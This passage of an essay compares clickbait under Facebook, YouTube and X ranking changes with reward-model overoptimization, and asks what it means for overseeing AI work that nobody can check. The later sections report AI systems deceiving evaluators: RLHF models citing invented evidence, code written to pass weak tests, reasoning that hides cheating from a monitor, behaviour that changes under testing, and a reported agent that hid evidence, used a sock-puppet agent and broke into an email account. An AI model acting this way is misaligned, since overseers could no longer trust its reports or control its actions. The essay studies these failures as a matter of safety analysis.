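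Chiou and Tucker (2025), in *Algorithms and Online News*, compared the visits that 136 news sites received from Facebook with those from Twitter, which had not changed its ranking. After Facebook changed its ranking, visits from Facebook fell by about 14 percent relative to those from Twitter. The youngest quarter of the sites lost about 37 percent, while the older sites showed no clear change. Chiou and Tucker suggest that newer sites relied more on engagement bait because they had fewer loyal readers.

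Sites that were good at attracting visitors from search engines recovered by January, and the others did not. The sites that recovered may have replaced engagement bait with something equally effective or found another way to game the feed. The number of people logging off Facebook also fell by about 20 percent relative to Twitter, which Chiou and Tucker interpret as a sign that users liked the result. But that estimate rests on only 12 observations, and staying longer on Facebook is another form of engagement.

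The main result is also uncertain. Chiou and Tucker count all of December as "after", although Facebook made its announcement on December 18. They also estimate that visits from Facebook had already fallen about 20 percent between October and November. That is larger than the effect they attribute to the new rule, though the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Some of the December drop could therefore be a continuation of an earlier decline.

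Platforms are still fighting engagement bait. In July 2026, X, formerly Twitter, said it would stop paying users who solicit engagement three or more times, for example by promising to follow everyone who replies (Hutchinson, *X updates its engagement bait detection*, 2026). X uses its AI system, Grok, to find these users and refers their accounts for possible suspension. Unlike Facebook's demotions, this rule takes away the money engagement bait earns.

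X's payments had encouraged copying too. In April the company introduced a system to identify the original creators of posts, and in July it said it could now recognize copies that people had edited, such as by adding watermarks or introductions. It counted 1.5 million stolen posts in one payment cycle.

### More comments, more outrage

In January 2018 Facebook changed its feed again, to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. Posts that friends and family shared or discussed would rank higher. Facebook said it wanted to make time on the platform more worthwhile, though staff also wanted to reverse a fall in engagement.

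The Wall Street Journal (2021) obtained internal documents about the results, in which Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism, which drew many comments and reactions. A team of data scientists wrote of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. They concluded that the heavy weight on reshared posts had made angry voices louder.

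*Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement* (Shaw, 2025) measured how sharing changed for 35 of the most popular American news outlets. In the year after the update, shares rose by roughly 23 percent from the year before at outlets below a certain reliability score and fell by roughly 20 percent at those above it. The scores came from a 2017 survey of the public. Visits to the outlets' own websites did not show the same shift, so a general change in the public's taste for news is unlikely to explain it.

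Shaw chose the dividing score that best fit the data, which tends to exaggerate the contrast between the groups. But a straight-line fit, which needs no dividing score, also showed that less reliable outlets did better. That relationship was weaker when Shaw compared only the three months on either side of the update.

Chiou and Tucker found no clear effect of the same update on how many visits news sites got from Facebook. The two results are compatible because Shaw studied shares instead of visits, and the mix of outlets can change while the total stays about the same.

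A shift towards less reliable outlets does not necessarily mean more clickbait, since Nickl and colleagues found similar headline trends at more and less reliable outlets. Shaw's evidence on divisive headlines is more relevant. Shaw had a language model rate the divisiveness of some headlines from 1 to 10, then used the ratings to train a cheaper model to score the rest. Before the update, each extra point of divisiveness was associated with about 860 more shares per article. Afterwards, it was associated with about 1,110 more at an outlet with a reliability score of 0.5. Shaw is more cautious about this result than the others because the model may have misjudged headlines.

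If publishers noticed that divisive headlines now earned more, they had a new reason to write them. An angry headline can get past all of Facebook's tests for clickbait because it doesn't have to withhold or exaggerate anything.

### YouTube moves from views to watch time

YouTube used to recommend videos that attracted many views, and a view began with a click. In a 2021 account of its system, YouTube gives the example of someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. The title and picture suggest that a video contains the highlights, but it shows a person in a bedroom talking about the match. The viewer tries another video and finds the same thing, and both count as views even though neither showed the highlights.

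In March 2012 YouTube began choosing suggested videos by how long people would spend watching, and it later did the same for search. In an interview that WNYC Studios broadcast, Cristos Goodrow, who led the work, compared the old method to recommending a shop's best-selling camera, and the new one to asking customers how much they liked the camera after buying it.

When YouTube began to optimize watch time, views fell by about 20 percent at once, while watch time rose. According to Businessworld, Goodrow later said that most videos with misleading titles and pictures began to disappear. This is the clearest report of success from any platform, and it is plausible because a video that people abandon after ten seconds gets almost no watch time. The rise in watch time is weaker evidence, since it shows that the optimization worked but doesn't establish that viewers were better off.

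Within months, creators were trying to game the new measure. YouTube reported in August 2012 that some had shortened their videos so that more viewers would finish them, while others had lengthened theirs to gain more minutes of viewing. It warned that neither tactic would necessarily work, because the company was trying to increase the length of the whole visit.

Bergen and Shaw reported in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (2019) that critics said watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. In 2015 YouTube noticed sensational tabloid videos on people's homepages and began to demote them. YouTube says that watch time was then 0.5 percent higher over two and a half months than it was without the limits. If so, the recommendation system had been making a prediction error, since showing these videos reduced watch time.

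### Asking viewers what they thought

YouTube also asks people to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts watch time as "valued" only if the viewer gives the video four or five. Since few people answer, YouTube trained a model to predict the ratings everyone else would give. YouTube checks the predictions against answers it kept out of the training data.

That check can catch prediction errors, but it cannot show whether a satisfied viewer has learned something false. YouTube gives the example of a viewer who is very happy with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. Ratings also depend on who answers. Bergen and Shaw describe loyal fans who praise whatever their favourite star uploads and organized groups that give bad ratings in protest.

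For news and information, YouTube therefore lets human evaluators overrule the audience. They follow published guidelines, and one of their questions is whether a video delivers on its promise, which is close to a direct test for clickbait. YouTube trains a model on their answers and uses it to rate all videos. In 2019 YouTube began to demote "borderline" videos that come close to breaking its rules, such as those that spread conspiracy theories. Americans then spent 70 percent less time watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to.

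Misleading titles persisted after these changes. In December 2024, more than twelve years after the move to watch time, YouTube (2024) announced stronger enforcement against videos whose titles or thumbnails promise something the video does not contain.

### Why this differs from retraining a reward model

The retraining formula of Gao and colleagues predicts that quality rises further with each new round of comparisons. Facebook and YouTube changed their rules many times, so by analogy users should have benefited from each change. YouTube's ratings model is the closest match to this retraining, because new ratings can correct its predictions about new kinds of video. Facebook's labelled headlines are similar.

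Most of the other changes were of a different kind. Retraining gives the reward model a better estimate of the same target, but minutes, comments and stars are different targets, each with its own faults. The toy model of headlines from earlier can show what this does. Suppose that publishers can also pad their articles, and let y be the amount of padding, from 0 to 1. With x as the share of tease and invented numbers again,

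minutes = (1 + 2x)(1 − x)(1 + y)

reader value = (1 + 2x)(1 − x)(1 − y/2)

Teasing headlines reduce the time people spend reading, because readers who feel cheated leave early. Padding keeps people on the page longer, but maximum padding halves an article's value.

| What publishers do | Tease (x) | Padding (y) | Reader value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize clicks | 1 | Makes no difference | 0 |
| Maximize minutes | 0.25 | 1 | 0.56 |
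| Write plainly, without padding | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Do what is best for readers | 0.25 | 0 | 1.125 |

Replacing clicks with minutes spent reading fixes the headline completely, since publishers then choose the amount of tease that suits readers best. Readers are better off than under clicks, but padding still leaves them worse off than plain, unpadded articles would. Measuring minutes more precisely would not help. The platform would have to measure something that padding lowers, such as whether readers thought the article was worth their time.

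The formula also assumes that the policy responds to each new reward model as it did to the last, but publishers learn from each change and can read the platform's announcements. Facebook told them which kinds of headline to avoid and promised to lift the penalty once they stopped. A publisher could respond by writing honest headlines or by finding a tease that the filter did not recognize. In the game that Immorlica and colleagues studied, creators likewise choose their mix of quality and gaming to suit the ranking rule.

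A platform also cannot return publishers to their starting point before each change. In the version that worked best, Wolf and colleagues did this with their language model. A newsroom continues from where it stopped, with the same staff, habits and need for traffic.

The long-term studies of headlines fit the view that pressure moved elsewhere. Rozado and colleagues found that American headlines kept becoming more negative until at least 2019, by which time Facebook had introduced three rounds of rules against clickbait. Those rules targeted headlines that withheld information or exaggerated, so they gave publishers no reason to change their tone. Teasing headlines may well have become rarer over the same years, but Upworthy's style had lost its novelty anyway.

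YouTube planned to introduce its latest rule gradually, starting in India, which offered a chance to separate these explanations. Researchers could have people check whether the titles of Indian news videos matched their contents, before the rule took effect and at intervals afterwards, and do the same in a country the rule had not yet reached. If misleading titles became rarer only in India, the rule would be the likely cause. Researchers could also use the same sample to see whether creators had switched to padding or outrage.

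## What does clickbait teach about overseeing work that nobody can check?

Clickbait is a limited guide to overseeing work that nobody can check, because readers can open an article and soon find out whether it delivered what the headline promised. Clickbait lasted anyway, so exposing a bad output is evidently not enough to stop it. But most of the remedies drawn from clickbait depend on somebody checking the output afterwards, and they weaken or fail when nobody can.

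### Who draws the lesson

In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that social media feeds are "an example of misaligned AI" because their algorithms identify people's short-term preferences and exploit them in ways that override long-term ones. The error he describes is in what is measured, since the algorithms correctly predict what will keep someone scrolling.

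getAbstract's *Human Compatible AI* summarizes an interview with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who says recommender algorithms learned to promote headlines that people tap on and then dislike. He adds that respected newspapers now write teasers too. He also makes the bolder claim that the algorithms change people. On a World Economic Forum podcast, he explained that such an algorithm treats each person as a history of clicks and chooses items to raise the rate of clicking in the long run. Many small nudges that make someone more predictable can therefore raise that rate more than showing them what they like today. Russell expects better AI to make this worse, since a system that understood human psychology could nudge people more effectively.

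He called the evidence suggestive but not conclusive, because the companies keep the data that would settle the question. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, reports that a Berkeley team including Russell found, using simulated users, that some recommender systems try to manipulate users' preferences. Extreme items also attract clicks immediately, so an algorithm that maximized only the next click might show them just as often. A platform could test this by giving some users an algorithm that maximizes the next click and others one that maximizes clicks over several months, then comparing how their tastes change.

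Paul Christiano, who helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, predicted in *What failure looks like* (2019) that machine learning would make people better at getting "what we can measure", which could lead to a slow catastrophe. It is easier, for instance, to reduce the number of crimes reported than the number committed. People would notice such gaps and fix the measures for a while, until the systems became too complicated for anyone to judge the fixes. In the comments on the essay, Christiano imagined AI systems that produce results people would rate as acceptable on video. The videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, and seeing the problem would require understanding facts beyond human comprehension.

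He returned to the theme in lectures in Toronto in November 2026. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) says that models learn to get high scores rather than to help people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

Critics of Altman's example disagree about what is wrong with it. Eli Lifland, who forecasts AI progress, worries most that nobody will be able to give a superintelligent system any intended goal, whether short-term or long-term, and thinks the feeds give the wrong impression of the problem. Mowshowitz quotes him in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* but finds the example useful. He argues that the feeds are already aligned with the companies that run them, and that people know how to make a feed serve its users better and why companies don't do it. He considers the general problem far harder. The newsletter jasmi.news cites the failure to design feeds that people are happy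 with as a reason for pessimism about alignment.

None of these people argues that clickbait and overoptimization have the same mechanism and the same remedies, and nobody else seems to have argued it in print. Altman and Russell use the feeds as a warning, and Christiano's argument doesn't depend on clickbait.

### Experience goods and credence goods

Economists sort goods by when a buyer learns their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished between goods that people can judge before buying and experience goods, such as a restaurant meal, which they can judge only afterwards. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may never learn. A car owner who pays for a new part often can't tell whether the old one needed replacing, because the car runs either way.

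An article is mostly an experience good, which means readers can judge its quality once they have read it. Work that its overseer lacks the time or skill to check is a credence good, because the overseer can't judge its quality even after receiving it. For example, a manager who asks a model to summarize 5,000 documents and reads none of them will see a clear summary whether or not it omits the one document that matters.

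The difference affects how well punishment works. Let g be what a producer gains from a misleading output, L what the producer loses if someone finds out, and p the chance of that happening. Misleading people pays whenever

g > pL

With clickbait, the probability of detection, p, is close to 1. If a teasing headline brings in 10 extra visits, losing more than 10 future visits is enough to deter it. If only one misleading output in 20 comes to light, the loss has to exceed 200 visits, and if none does, no penalty is large enough.

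Clickbait has been harder to deter than this reasoning suggests because L is small. A disappointed reader has lost perhaps a minute, may not remember which site was to blame, and finds teasing headlines on rival sites too.

Clickbait shows that being able to check work doesn't guarantee good work. It doesn't follow that work nobody can check must turn out even worse, because the two cases differ in other ways. For example, a laboratory can stop a training run on its own authority, but no publisher can call off the competition for clicks.

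The two kinds of good also overlap. Readers learn whether an article delivered what its headline promised, but often not whether the article is true. In Serra-Garcia's experiment with paid writers, many readers came away believing that doctors recommend a change of diet, and had no reason to complain because they didn't know this was false.

### Answers that convince without being right

In the 2024 paper *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied what can happen when evaluators struggle to check answers. They trained models to win approval for answering questions about long passages and solving programming problems. The researchers had the correct answers for both tasks. People then had three to ten minutes to judge whether each of the models' answers was right.

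Training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs. Without being asked to, the models learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own simple tests.

A hypothetical example shows how rewarding approval alone can produce this result. Suppose that of 100 answers, 60 are right, 10 are wrong but convincing, and 30 are obviously wrong. Evaluators approve the 70 that look right, so one in seven approved answers is wrong. If training only turns the obvious errors into convincing ones, evaluators approve all 100, and two in five are wrong. This can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone, because training rewards any answer that evaluators approve.

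Wen and colleagues could count the accepted errors only because they had an answer key. Their models were weak by 2026 standards, and evaluators with more time or better tools would probably have caught more errors, so the size of the effect may differ in current systems.

In a November 2026 interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano expected better graders and fixes for particular reward hacks to work for the next few generations of models. But he thought no current approach was more likely than not to let people control superintelligence. Carl Shulman, who debated with Christiano below the 2019 essay, was more hopeful. He expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it to build better-aligned AI, and to largely undo the manipulation that comes from maximizing clicks on Facebook.

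An assistant could read an article and tell someone whether it delivers what its headline promises before they click, and the person could open a few articles to see whether the assistant was right. With work that nobody can check, the person can't test the assistant this way, so its verdict is also a credence good.

### A measure that nobody optimizes

A newsroom could keep one measure of reader benefit out of every decision about headlines. For example, it could ask a random sample of readers each month whether they would have opened an article had they known what was in it. Editors would then see if click-through rates rose while those answers got worse. Similarly, the downturn in the 2022 experiments was visible because no policy trained on the gold score.

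The measure stays useful only if people don't use it to choose between models. Suppose a laboratory trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score on its reserved test. If all 20 are equally good and their scores differ only by luck, the released version will score about 1.9 standard deviations above the average. Retesting it on fresh questions would correct that, but repeated selection can also favour models that exploit flaws in the test.

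Training on a measure reserved for checking does more damage. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, had one model monitor another's written reasoning for signs of cheating on programming tasks. This caught far more cheating than looking only at the second model's actions. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the second model's reward. A little of this training improved its behaviour, but with too much, it kept cheating and its reasoning no longer revealed the intention.

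Without ground truth, you can see whether a reserved measure disagrees with the one being optimized, but not which is right. If both rely on quick human impressions, they may agree because the same convincing answer fools both sets of people. The best substitute for ground truth is a small number of expensive checks. Specialists can spend days on a few randomly chosen outputs, or developers can mix in tasks whose answers they already know. The second method works only if the known tasks resemble the others and the model can't tell them apart.

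### Waiting for later outcomes

Publishers could also judge headlines by the subscriptions they keep. A trick that wins a click is less likely to win a renewal, but renewals are a slow and noisy measure. Suppose that teasing headlines raise monthly cancellations from 2.0 to 2.1 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, a publisher would have to show one group of subscribers only teasing headlines and another group none for a month, with about 315,000 people in each group. The test still wouldn't show which headlines caused the extra cancellations.

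Some AI work allows the same treatment. A forecast turns out right or wrong, and badly written code may fail within months, so these credence goods become experience goods if users wait. Waiting doesn't help with errors that users never discover, because they won't cancel a subscription over them.

Later records can also be less reliable than they look. *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (2019) describes a model meant to identify people at risk of a stroke. The data recorded a billing code, which patients received only if they had access to medical care, saw a doctor and had the right tests. The model had largely learned to identify people who use health care a lot. Developers who wait for users to report failures face the same problem, because they will hear mostly from users who can detect the failures.

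### Stopping early and staying close

Stopping early works best when developers know where quality peaks. Gao and colleagues could predict the height of the peak for reward models of different sizes, but only after measuring gold scores for many of them. They also found weak evidence that reward models with equal prediction error on reserved comparisons withstand optimization equally well, regardless of model size and amount of training data. If this holds generally, developers could use reserved comparisons to judge how hard to optimize. But those comparisons come from the same raters as the training data, so they can't reveal errors that the raters share.

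Developers still have reason to be cautious when they can't tell where the peak is. Under the best-of-n formula, stopping at half the peak distance keeps 75 percent of the maximum gain, while going twice as far as the peak keeps none of it. Under the reinforcement learning formula, stopping at half the distance keeps 85 percent and going twice as far keeps 61 percent. If developers' estimate of the distance could be off by a factor of two either way, stopping short loses less than going too far.

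This reasoning assumes that optimization helps at first. With headlines, it may hurt readers from the start, in which case it is best not to optimize at all. Without ground truth, developers can't tell which situation they are in.

A limit on distance seems easier to apply, because the logarithmic rule that Aouad and colleagues propose needs only the number of comparisons. If the limit grows one for one with the logarithm of that number, doubling the comparisons allows another 0.69 nats, roughly the distance that best-of-n adds when the number of candidates doubles. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would allow another 6.2 nats.

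But the number of comparisons doesn't show whether they are right. When Aouad and colleagues added random errors, 33.6 percent of the labels in their largest dataset changed, and the peak gold score still grew roughly as predicted. Those errors favoured no particular style and were most common between answers of similar quality, so they largely averaged out. If raters consistently prefer the more convincing answer, their errors don't average out, and a developer with a million such comparisons would let the model move further in the wrong direction. The researchers left tests with human preferences to future work.

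A distance limit therefore survives without ground truth as a guard against misprediction, but it can't correct a bad measure.

### Deception, hidden errors and speed

Headline writers may mislead readers, but they rarely need to mislead the editors who oversee them, because editors want clicks too. A headline also can't change when a researcher looks at it, whereas AI systems can recognize a test and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator is looking for, as Christiano said in one of the Toronto lectures (reported in Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

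Field reports that Christiano described a more elaborate case from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. To complete a task, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the software's maintainer blocked it, the agent hid the evidence and created a second agent, which posed as a user of the product and vouched for the request. The first agent also broke into the maintainer's email. The closest newsroom equivalent would be a writer who invented satisfied readers to fool the editor, and studies of headlines and clicks would not reveal the deception.

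Known cases of clickbait also leave out errors that nobody noticed. Surveys, complaints and lost visits reveal errors only when readers feel let down. Coders can compare a summary with its source, as Serra-Garcia's coders did, but this reveals only errors that can be checked against the source. The known cases therefore make misleading work look easier to detect than it is.

Clickbait also developed slowly. Headlines changed over two decades, and even Upworthy's rise and fall took about two years, which gave readers, rivals and platforms time to respond. A training run can put a model through many rounds of selection in days, before anyone outside the laboratory sees the result. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering April 2025 update three days after releasing it. Flattery is easy to spot, though, and users would have had nothing to report if the update had instead introduced subtle mistakes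 into work they couldn't check.
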